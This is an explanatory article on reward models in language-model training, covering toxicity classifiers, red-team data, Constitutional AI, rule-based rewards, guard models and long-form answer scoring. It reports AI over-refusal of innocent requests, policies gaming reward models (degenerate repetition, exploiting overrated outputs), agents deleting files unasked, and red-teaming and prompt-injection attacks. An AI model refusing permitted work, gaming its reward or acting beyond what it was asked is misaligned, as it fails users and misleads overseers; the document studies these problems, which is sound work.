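# Reward models for safety and for long-form helpfulness in language model training

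## What reward models are and what the two kinds judge

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, where a higher number means a better response. Developers use reward models late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to write fluent text, to make its answers useful and safe. Nobody can write a formula for a good explanation or a considerate reply, but people can usually pick the better of two. Developers train the reward model on many of these choices so that it can score text no person has read. Researchers call the language model being trained the "policy". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls reward models "preference models" in its papers.

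Some reward models penalise toxic or harmful text. Others reward long explanatory answers for being useful, accurate and complete. Both kinds use many of the same methods.

### Learning a score from comparisons

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) described a method that several later projects copied. Labellers read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, then chose the better summary. Each choice is a pairwise label, meaning a judgment that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. The team then took a language model that could already write summaries, added a small layer that outputs a single number, and trained the resulting model on these choices.

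Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how preference works. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every item a hidden strength and sets the chance that a judge picks item i over item j at i's share of their combined strength, p_i / (p_i + p_j). If each strength is the exponential of a score r, then, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step, the fraction reduces to a function of the gap between the two scores:

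P(better preferred to worse) = σ(r(x, better) − r(x, worse)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the network so that the labellers' actual choices become as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss over all the pairs:

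loss = −log σ(r(x, better) − r(x, worse))

Suppose the model scores one summary a point above another. If the labeller chose the higher-scored summary, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeller chose the other one, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and the correction to the score gap is nearly three times as strong. Pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly change the model.

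The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself. For a given difference, the loss is the same whether both responses are excellent or both are dreadful, so no particular score separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. Stiennon and colleagues set a zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that their human-written reference summaries averaged 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and its effects in use, rather than by its raw scores.

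In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic checked how well their reward models were calibrated. For a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the difference between its scores for two responses predicted human choices very well. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly under-confident.

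The Bradley–Terry model also makes assumptions that real judgments often break. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference between two answers' scores matters, and it doesn't matter which annotator judged. The single-number assumption is the most awkward for answers that must be both safe and informative. If one answer is more accurate and the other more tactful, a single score must weigh accuracy against tact, and that weighting comes from the labellers' habits rather than a deliberate choice.

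### Labels on single responses

A pointwise label judges one response on its own, as safe or unsafe, correct or incorrect. A classifier trained on such labels outputs a probability p that the label applies. Its loss is −log p when the label applies and −log(1 − p) when it does not. The classifier usually computes p with the same sigmoid as before, but p can be interpreted without comparing the response to another one. A developer can therefore block every response whose probability of being unsafe is above 0.9, and two responses to the same prompt can both fail. A yes-or-no label does not record degree, so a barely acceptable answer and a superb one receive the same label.

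*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has both kinds of label on the same set of answers, which a language model gave to provocative questions. Annotators first marked each question-answer pair safe or unsafe, then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The harmlessness ranking had to put safe answers above unsafe ones, so the pointwise labels determined the order between those two groups and the comparisons determined the order within each. In the larger release, annotators agreed on about 82% of the safety labels but on only 62% of the helpfulness comparisons and 61% of the harmlessness comparisons. Part of that difference probably comes from pairs of nearly equal merit, where a forced choice is close to random.

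The right form of label for a task seems to depend on whether the property being judged comes in degrees. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared models trained to tell good responses from bad with models trained only to imitate good ones. The comparison-trained models did much better on graded tasks, such as judging the quality of a summary, but had almost no advantage on binary tasks, such as judging whether code passes its tests. The quality of an explanation clearly comes in degrees. It is less clear that safety does, and designers of safety reward models have not all treated it the same way.

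### How training uses the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so, over many thousands of prompts. With nothing to restrain it, this process drifts toward whatever text scores highest, including text unlike anything the labellers ever compared. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

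R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If training has made some response 100 times more probable than it was, the log ratio is about 4.6, and with β at 0.1 that response has to earn an extra 0.46 points to break even. Stiennon and colleagues gave two purposes for the term: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single style of output, and it keeps responses close to the kind that the reward model saw in training.

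It is unclear how much the penalty achieves. Bai and colleagues set β at 0.001, which took less than a tenth of a point off the reward at the divergences they typically saw, and they suspected the penalty was unnecessary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports an experiment with two reward models, one used to train the policy and a "gold" one that stood for the true objective. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the score on the training reward model but did not measurably raise the score on the gold one.

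Best-of-n sampling needs no further training of the policy. The policy writes n responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This takes extra compute at answering time, since n − 1 responses are thrown away. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives an upper limit on the drift from the starting model of log n − (n − 1)/n. The limit is about 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64, the values of n that *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used for a question-answering model that searches the web. Going from 4 to 64 samples therefore raises the limit only about fivefold. Best-of-n still selects for high scores, however, so with a large enough n it will also find responses that the reward model overrates.

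### What the scores are meant to measure

Toxicity is a property of the text itself, which is toxic if it contains, for example, insults, threats or slurs. Much research took its working definition from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that has run a free scoring service called Perspective API since 2017. The service's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. It also lists separate scores for insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks and other attributes. The definition suits comment threads better than a language model's answer to one user, which has no surrounding discussion for anyone to leave.

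*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied the service. It found that annotators were told to accept comments that were either rude or likely to make someone leave a discussion, although the public definition requires both. The service scored text without its speaker or context, and its scores, between 0 and 1, corresponded neither to how severe the harm was nor to how common it was. The service also read only the first 501 characters of each input, roughly eighty words, so a slur in the third paragraph of a long answer would not affect the score unless the researcher had split the answer. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

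Whether a response is harmless depends on the request: it must neither abuse anyone nor help the user do harm. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes harmlessness as causing no offence and providing no dangerous assistance. Toxicity overlaps only with the part about offence. To judge dangerous assistance, a scorer has to see the question, because a sentence such as "twice that amount would do it" is innocent after a question about baking powder but not after one about poison. Ji and colleagues judged the question and answer together, and counted a pair as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to financial crime. Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers decide what harmlessness meant. The crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into helping with something like a bank robbery or into using toxic language, so a reward model trained on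 their comparisons learns to judge a mix of both kinds of harm.

Helpfulness is how well a response serves what the user legitimately asked for, but datasets differ on whether harm should affect that judgment. Askell and colleagues ask the assistant to attempt a task as long as it is not harmful. Ji and colleagues had annotators judge helpfulness without considering harm, so an accurate recipe for methamphetamine rates as both helpful and extremely harmful. Their convention is convenient for anyone who wants two separate scores, but a high helpfulness score under it doesn't mean the assistant should have given that answer.

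Long-form question answering means answering an open question with an explanation of a paragraph or more. Researchers define its limits differently, and *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) gives the strictest definition. A long-form question must express a single, well-defined need for information that only a detailed, multi-sentence answer can meet, and the answer must rest on facts, reasoning or concepts. The definition excludes requests for personal advice, opinions, recommendations, code and creative writing, as well as questions that a single fact or a yes or no would settle. Even with this definition, annotators agreed only moderately on a harder batch of 100 questions, with a chance-corrected score of 0.55.

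Helpfulness in long-form answers is much narrower than helpfulness in general. When Jahan and colleagues filtered about 900,000 prompts from public preference datasets, about 300,000 questions remained, though the filter also dropped prompts that the sorting model was unsure how to classify. General helpfulness data includes poems, shopping advice and debugging help, so a reward model trained on it may be poor at judging whether an account of plate tectonics is complete. Safety scoring still applies to long-form answers, since an account of how nerve agents act on the body can be accurate, thorough and dangerous.

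### Cases that pull the definitions apart

| Response | Toxic? | Harmless? | Helpful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous, correct instructions for a crime | No | No | Only if harm is left out of account |
| Accurate answer that insults the user | Yes | No, though the harm is mild | Mostly |
| Fluent explanation with one false sentence | No | Usually | Depends on the sentence |
| Refusal of an innocent question | No | Yes | No |

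A toxicity classifier passes the courteous accomplice and flags the rude expert, which is the wrong way round for anyone worried about crime.

The false sentence is the hardest of the four to catch, because nothing in its wording shows that it is false. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on an example in which a user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply admits ignorance and suggests a web search. The other confidently explains the process in several paragraphs but says there are 270 electors in all, when there are 538. The models strongly favoured the wrong explanation. Anthropic researchers had written it, so it differed from the model-generated text in the training data, which may account for part of the error. The labels were also a weak guide to factual accuracy. The team told crowdworkers that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking,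 and saw them often choose responses with dead links.

Reward models make the opposite error with refusals. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained reward models only on harmlessness comparisons and tested them on innocent questions that look dangerous. The models scored the proper answer above the refusal in 5.76% of cases, while random guessing would have done so in 50%. A result so far below chance means the models had learned to reward refusal itself. They were small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and larger ones may do better.

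The same experiment bears on whether safety reward models and long-form helpfulness reward models differ in kind or only in their data. Tanwar and Atanasova trained their helpful and harmless models with the same architecture and Bradley–Terry loss, changing only the comparisons, and the resulting scorers disagreed on most tasks. This suggests that the difference comes from the data, although their helpfulness data was general and not long-form. Toxicity classifiers point towards a difference in kind, because they learn from pointwise labels and don't take the question as input. Safety may also have a ceiling that explanation lacks, since a refusal leaves little to improve, while an explanation can always be more accurate or more complete. The answer could also help explain why, according to one claim from 2023, safety reward models had received more study by then. If the two kinds differ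 only in their data, the likeliest reason is that safety labels were easier or cheaper to collect.

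## Reward models for toxicity and harmlessness

Early safety rewards reused labels that people had made for another purpose. In 2019 Jigsaw published about 1.8 million online comments with raters' toxicity labels. Developers could train a classifier on them and use it to score a language model's output. Later, developers paid crowdworkers to compare a chatbot's replies, then had a language model make the comparisons, and then wrote their standards as explicit rules.

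### Toxicity classifiers as rewards

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a small early language model from OpenAI, to continue sentences without abuse. Their reward model started from BERT, a 110-million-parameter network that processes text but does not generate it. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters had called it toxic and as non-toxic if none had, which gave them 144,334 toxic comments and 1,264,764 non-toxic ones. They dropped the about 396,000 comments that only a minority of raters had called toxic, so the classifier learned its main task without borderline cases.

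The same network learned five side tasks: naming the kind of abuse, and detecting mentions of gender, religion, race or ethnicity, and sexual orientation. Faal and colleagues hoped these tasks would stop it from treating the mention of a group as a sign of abuse. With the side tasks, it caught 90% of toxic comments, compared with 71% for a classifier trained on toxicity alone. Precision, the share of flagged comments that were toxic, rose from 83% to 89%.

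In the reinforcement learning stage, GPT-2 continued a prompt by up to 20 tokens (word fragments), and the classifier gave the result a positive reward if it was clean and a negative one if it was toxic. The team subtracted a KL penalty from the reward and adjusted the penalty's strength β during training to target a divergence of 18 from the original model, nearly six times the upper limit for best-of-64 sampling. The penalty was still essential because, without it, the policy produced continuations that repeated one word fragment to the end, which no toxicity classifier would score as toxic.

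The team drew 20 continuations of each prompt and scored them with Perspective API. On toxic prompts, the original GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation 70% of the time, and the trained policy did so 4% of the time. The best of three rival methods, which trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic text, reached 45%. Another rival, DExperts, steers the choice of each word with two extra models, one trained on clean text and one on toxic text. Its average worst-case toxicity was slightly higher than that of the original GPT-2, although the team had chosen it for its strong results in earlier work, so the test of DExperts may not have been fair. Perspective is also Jigsaw's classifier, so it may make some of the same mistakes as a reward model trained on Jigsaw's comments.

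Reinforcement learning of this kind starts after a model has learned to imitate abuse. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied a classifier's scores earlier, during pretraining. They split 1.95 million documents into sentences and scored each sentence with Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments. They then put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, depending on whether its score passed a threshold. They trained a model of GPT-2's size on all the text, including the markers, and then used the "good" marker to prompt it to write less toxic text.

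Samples from this model had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same documents in the ordinary way. Adding the markers only for the last half of training reduced toxicity less. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty after ordinary pretraining, but dropped it because the results were not competitive. Detoxify supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so the thirteenfold drop is weak evidence that the model produces less of the abuse Detoxify fails to recognise. When another language model searched for prompts that would provoke offensive replies from the model, the average toxicity of those replies kept rising through all ten rounds.

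Both experiments belong to an earlier period. Their models had 124 million parameters and only continued text, while an assistant has to answer requests.

### What comment classifiers miss

A comment classifier detects abusive wording, but a language model can do harm without it. Earlier work at Anthropic had shown that a model produced less toxic text on a fixed set of test sentences if its prompt contained 14 example conversations with a considerate assistant. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) found that these examples made no discernible difference to how often crowdworkers succeeded in provoking harmful responses in conversation. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that fixed sentences are an easier test than a determined person. The crowdworkers could also pursue harms that a toxicity score does not cover. Among the five most common kinds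 of attack, those seeking non-violent wrongdoing such as lying or cheating succeeded relatively often.

Toxicity classifiers also flag harmless text as toxic, and this affects some groups more than others. Faal and colleagues summarise three earlier studies of the problem. Dixon and colleagues (2018) found that toxicity classifiers had high false-positive rates on text that mentions often-attacked groups, such as Muslims, Jews and Black people, probably because the words for these groups appear so often in attacks in the training comments that the classifier treats the words themselves as evidence of toxicity. A website that moderates with such a classifier wrongly hides some comments. Using the classifier as a reward has a broader effect, because the policy can raise its score by avoiding the subject. Xu and colleagues (2021) and Welbl and colleagues (2021) found that detoxified models became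 worse at covering marginalised groups and handling their dialects, and that stronger detoxification increased the bias.

Faal and colleagues added side tasks to their reward model as a remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. The team prompted each policy with text mentioning particular groups. The original GPT-2 produced a toxic continuation for 45% of prompts about African Americans and 37% of prompts about European Americans. After training, both figures were about 1.8%, though the figure for Asian Americans was 3.4%. The gap in toxic output had mostly closed, but a policy that generates little of substance about a group would also score well on this test.

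Perplexity, which measures how unlike ordinary text the output is, was the closest thing to a check on substance. It stayed level or fell for every racial group but rose from 71 to 95 for religion. Prompts about a group are also weak evidence of how the policy handles that group's dialect. The team did not report a policy trained against the plain classifier, so the side tasks' share of the improvement is unknown.

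### Learning harm from red-team conversations

Ganguli and colleagues trained a reward model on labels collected during red teaming, in which people write prompts intended to make a model produce harmful output. Their 324 American crowdworkers attacked an assistant in open conversation. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The team trained the reward model to give the less harmful reply a higher score. The workers made 38,961 attacks, which Anthropic released alongside its helpful and harmless dataset. The attacks include requests for slurs and attempts to extract home addresses, spread misinformation or get advice on violence.

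The instructions did not define "harmful". The team considered the concept complex and subjective, so it left each worker to decide. A good argument for this is that reviewers who later sorted a sample of the attacks into 20 topics often chose "Other", so a definition written in advance would probably have missed some kinds of harm.

The drawback is that nobody can say what standard the reward model learned, except that it came from these particular workers. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attacks. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, 94 were white, one was Hispanic and none was under 25. Workers also disagreed about how successful the attacks were. The team had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks and compared their ratings with the attacker's own. On a five-point scale, chance-corrected agreement was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give.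 Reducing the scale to yes or no raised it to 0.49. The reward model was trained on pairwise choices rather than these ratings of whole conversations, but disagreement about what counts as harm probably affected both. Judging some attacks also required expertise. The team did not know whether its workers could tell working bomb instructions from useless ones, which are much less harmful.

The team then used the reward model in two ways. In the first, a form of best-of-n sampling, the assistant wrote 16 replies and the system showed only the two that scored as least harmful. This version was the hardest to provoke at every model size, though the team thought this was largely because it was evasive. The other version used reinforcement learning, and its harmlessness scores improved steadily as the model grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. However, those scores came from the same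 kind of reward model used to train it, and the attackers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size, so the improvement is less certain than it appears from the scores.

### Labels from a model that applies written principles

Models learned to give evasive replies because Anthropic's crowdworkers had treated "I can't answer that" as a good response to a harmful request. Correcting this by hand would have required collecting a new set of comparisons. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model guided by 16 written principles.

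The process begins with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which will usually comply with a harmful request. For example, when a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app. The researchers then prompt the same model to criticise its reply against a principle and rewrite it. The new reply advises against the break-in because it invades the neighbour's privacy. The researchers repeat this over many prompts and train on the revised replies to produce a second, less harmful assistant.

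The reward model comes next. The milder assistant writes two replies, A and B, to a red-team prompt. A separate language model reads both, along with a principle drawn at random, and answers a multiple-choice question about which is better. One principle asks it to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The probability q that it gives to A becomes the label, so the loss from the human-labelled case gains a second term:

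loss = −q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(Δ)), where Δ = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

This loss is lowest when σ(Δ) equals q, which happens when the score gap Δ is log[q / (1 − q)]. If the labelling model is 70% sure of A, the reward model should score A higher by 0.85. With a plain yes-or-no label, q is 1 and the loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows. Bai and colleagues got much better results with the graded labels.

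They also let the labelling model reason in writing before it chose, which made its judgments more accurate but pushed q close to 0 or 1. They therefore limited q to between 0.4 and 0.6, which kept the target gap for each comparison at or below 0.41. Without this limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

The final reward model learned from 182,831 of these machine-labelled harmlessness comparisons and 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained with human harmlessness labels, and the team found it almost never evasive. The comparison was not quite even, because the crowdworkers judging the assistants had been told to prefer replies that explained an objection over replies that dodged the question, while the people who provided the human harmlessness labels had not. Part of the improvement may therefore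 come from better labelling criteria rather than from machine labelling. The new method did make the criteria easier to change, since revising a principle takes computing time but no new human labels.

Policies trained for too long with this method became harsh, or added stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to red-team prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

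### Graded rules with fitted weights

A principle about wise and friendly people leaves the labelling model a lot of discretion. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted a reward that would enforce a detailed company policy, and found that human labels were not precise enough either. In one of their experiments at OpenAI, some annotators preferred replies that gave suicidal users an American hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country.

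Their policy assigns each kind of request one of three responses. A request for criminal advice, hateful content or illegal sexual content gets a short apology and a plain refusal. Someone who talks of wanting to harm themselves gets a sympathetic reply that acknowledges their feelings but withholds methods. Safe requests get an answer, even when they touch on these subjects. The team then broke each type of response down into propositions, yes-or-no statements such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user's morals". Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind chatbot, had also relied on separate rules, but people judged whether it broke them. Here a language model acts as the grader. It reads the request, the reply and one proposition, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes a number φᵢ. The total reward is

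R(total) = R(helpful) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where R(helpful) comes from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons. There are about 20 features for each type of response.

The weights come from synthetic examples. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four replies to order. If the right response was a refusal, these would be a perfect refusal, two faulty ones and one containing the forbidden material, so the researchers knew the correct ranking without asking anyone. They then chose the weights that minimised this loss over pairs of replies:

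loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

Suppose the helpfulness reward model scores instructions for a crime 2 points above a polite refusal. The loss starts at 3 and reaches zero only when the rules add 3 points more to the refusal than to the instructions. Beyond that margin, the pair no longer affects the fit. Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The only human labels came from the researchers, who marked 518 replies to tune the grader's instructions.

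The team compared three policies, and researchers who did not know which was which judged the replies:

| Reward used in training | Replies without unsafe content | Innocent requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the two columns into a single score that weights them equally. The policy trained with rules scores 97.1, and the one trained on human comparisons scores 91.7. The policy with no safety training scores 95.8, so the measure penalizes permissive models only lightly. Only 70 of the prompts called for a refusal. A larger test used 790 unsafe prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, as one of the judges. It rated 95.2% of the replies from the rule-trained policy as safe, against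 98.8% with human comparisons and 85.7% with helpfulness training alone. Training with rules led to far fewer needless refusals than training on human comparisons but some more unsafe replies, which is a good tradeoff for rude jokes and possibly a bad one for weapons.

The human comparisons had to be corrected before they worked even this well. The first policy trained on them refused every innocent request in the test set. Only a third of the innocent prompts in the data came with a refusal ranked as a bad answer, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training comparisons, but that was enough to cause the refusals. The researchers fixed the problem by adding a refusal to the low-ranked replies for each innocent prompt.

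Written rules also address part of the complaint about comment classifiers. Under OpenAI's example policy, the model should comply when a user asks about the history of a slur, even though the text has to contain the slur. A classifier that scores only the wording cannot make that exception. People outside the company can also read a rule and object to it, which they can't do with thousands of private labels.

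But a rule is useful only if the grader applies it accurately. OpenAI's largest grader judged the propositions correctly 94% of the time and its smallest 44%. Mu and colleagues also warn that replacing people with language models may magnify the models' biases. For example, a grader that misclassifies an unfamiliar dialect as insolent would mark the reply as judgmental or rude, and no one could detect that bias by reading the rule.

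OpenAI has used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, according to its paper *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. Mu and colleagues expected the method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a high-quality essay. About twenty yes-or-no statements can describe a good refusal. If a good explanation can't be described this way, that would be one reason safety rewards advanced sooner than helpfulness rewards.

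### Guard models and rubrics

By 2025 the classifier had returned in a stronger form, the guard model, which is a language model trained to label requests and replies as safe or unsafe. Companies use guards to filter conversations, and the labels can also serve as rewards. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a guard as its only reward became almost perfectly safe by refusing an extreme share of requests. A guard can recognize much more than a comment classifier can, but it gives refusals the maximum reward, so the policy gains nothing by attempting a harder response.

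The team's second version penalised refusals and added a quality score from a general reward model. Safety rose from about 60% to over 97%, as measured by a different guard model, without the excessive refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) similarly discourages refusals on harmless prompts. It averages a general reward model's score with a refusal score from GPT-5-mini, which grades replies on five levels, from a direct answer to one that scolds the user or ends the conversation.

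Agents are language models that act through tools, for example by searching the web or deleting files. They create a further difficulty because they can do damage before they write a reply. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) computes an agent's reward from a rubric, a checklist that covers four dimensions: which tools the agent calls, what inputs it gives them, whether its final response is safe, and whether it helps with legitimate tasks. GPT-5.1 writes the criteria for each training task, such as "must call the search tool". Ordinary programs check nearly all of them, and a language model judges only whether the response is a refusal.

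The reward for each dimension is 2p − 1, where p is the weighted share of criteria that the agent met. An agent that meets four of five equally weighted criteria scores 0.6, and one that meets none scores −1. The total reward is a weighted average over the dimensions. A run that hits the length limit before finishing gets −0.5 regardless of what the agent did. The team also deducts 0.6 when the agent leaves out its written reasoning, because the agent might otherwise learn to drop the reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria.

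Loye and colleagues compared this with two simpler rewards. One was a fixed rule that gave credit for refusing harmful requests and for using tools on innocent ones, and the other was a Qwen3Guard model. The figures below average four tests of unsafe behaviour, and lower is safer:

| Model | Before training | Fixed rule | Guard model | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7% | 24.2% | 26.0% | 15.9% |
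| Qwen3-14B | 54.8% | 26.4% | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1% | Training failed | Training failed | 28.2% |

The rubric leads by a wide margin on the first model and by less than 2 points on the second. On the third, both simpler rewards left the model repeating itself or unable to use its tools. Training with the rubric made the models only slightly worse at using tools, with Qwen3-8B falling from 83.7% to 79.5% on a standard test. In one example, a user asked to clear unnecessary files. Most of the other trained models started deleting, while the rubric-trained one pointed out the risk and asked for confirmation.

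The researchers also removed one dimension at a time. Safety fell by 12 points without the criteria for the final response and by 5.7 without those for tool choice, so judging the final response contributed the most, even for agents. Removing the criteria for tool inputs raised safety by 6.2 points but made the agent worse at its tasks. The training tasks were all synthetic, and the hardest attacks, which placed malicious instructions directly in the prompt, still succeeded against the trained Qwen3-14B 78% of the time.

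The weights in a checklist can mislead, even though anyone can read them. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied rubric rewards in general, in which a language model gives each criterion a continuous score. It defines a criterion's gain as the difference between its average score when a response truly meets it and its average score when the response does not. A criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by its gain. If the judge's scores differ more between responses that meet and fail a criterion about apologies than between those that meet and fail one about dangerous detail, apologies will count for more, even with equal weights.

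When Fan and colleagues rescaled every criterion to the same gain using the true answers, the share of response groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because rescaling also magnified the noise in the uncertain scores. Limiting how far any single criterion could separate two responses worked better. RUBAS largely avoids the problem because programs decide most of its criteria. OpenAI's rules are more prone to it because they rely on a grader's probabilities, although weights fitted to known rankings probably correct some of the imbalance.

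## Reward models that score a long answer as a whole

A holistic reward model gives a whole answer one score, which it learns from people's choices between complete answers. Unlike OpenAI's rules, this approach doesn't require anyone to write down what makes an answer good. But each choice has to cover usefulness, truth and completeness together, including qualities that the person choosing may not be able to check.

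### Comparing answers that come with references

Nakano and colleagues built WebGPT by training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, to answer questions using a search engine. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of things such as why society treats certain words as bad. The model issues text commands to search Bing, follow links, scroll and quote passages. When it stops browsing, it writes an answer from the quoted passages and cites them.

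GPT-3 first learned to browse by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations. Labellers then compared about 21,500 pairs of the model's answers. About 16,000 of these comparisons trained the reward model, and the rest tested it.

The team required references so that labellers could judge accuracy without doing their own research. Checking an arbitrary claim can take expertise, and two people may check it differently. It is much easier to check whether a quoted passage backs the claim. Labellers therefore judged whether each claim was "supported", meaning that it was backed by a reliable reference or was common knowledge.

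A labeller rated the trustworthiness of the sources, marked how well each claim was supported, and compared the answers on several qualities before giving an overall verdict, though most of these steps were usually optional. For the verdict, the instructions gave most weight to unsupported information, then to whether the answer dealt with the core question, then to extra helpful information, followed by coherence and irrelevant material. A comparison took about 10 minutes on average, so the whole set took roughly 3,600 hours.

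Training used only the overall verdict and ignored the difference between "better" and "much better". A tie counted as a 50% chance that each answer was better. The team also tried having the reward model predict some of the detailed ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy on held-out comparisons. The detailed ratings may have added little information for predicting overall verdicts beyond what the verdicts already provided. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the reward model's size raised it by about 0.4.

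The best system used best-of-64 sampling with the 175-billion-parameter model. Labellers preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. A model that only imitated the demonstrators would probably not pass 50%, so the system seems to have learned something from the comparisons that it did not learn from the demonstrations.

The figure was 69% against the highest-voted Reddit answer. For this test, the team removed the citations and gave new contractors much shorter instructions, to get closer to an ordinary reader's judgment. Nakano and colleagues still consider this result the less meaningful of the two, because many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort answers and because people post there for simple, original explanations. The contractors' instructions did not mention simplicity or originality.

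### Why best-of-64 beat reinforcement learning

The team also used the reward model for reinforcement learning, with less success. Labellers preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitation-trained model's answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning. On the Bradley–Terry scale, these are gaps of 0.75 and 0.32, so best-of-64 gained more than twice as much. Combining the two methods added little.

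Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. Sixty-four attempts use far more computing power at answering time. They also cover many more websites, and the system can choose among the results after seeing what each search found, while a single attempt is limited to what it finds. Best-of-n also avoids the careful tuning that reinforcement learning needs.

The last reason is that most of the answers in the reward model's training data came from imitation-trained models and best-of-n selection. The data included few answers of the kind that reinforcement learning drifts towards, so the model's scores for them were probably less reliable and easier to exploit.

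### Support is easier to check than truth

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained to back each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. Raters saw two answers at a time, marked whether each was plausible and whether its quotation supported it, then chose between them. The reward model was trained on 33,242 rated pairs. Its loss was the average of a pairwise loss and a classification loss for predicting whether an answer was both plausible and supported.

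On 121 ELI5 questions, raters judged 67% of the answers from the best version of GopherCite both plausible and supported. GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" whenever the reward fell below a threshold. When it skipped about 30% of the questions, the share rose to 80% for those it answered. A pairwise loss alone doesn't give any score a fixed meaning, so the pointwise labels may have helped make the threshold useful.

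Reinforcement learning did better here than it had for WebGPT. Combined with best-of-16, it produced the 67% result, while best-of-64 without it reached 58%. On short factual questions, best-of-64 alone scored higher, at 80% versus 75%. These gaps are small for tests of little more than 100 questions each.

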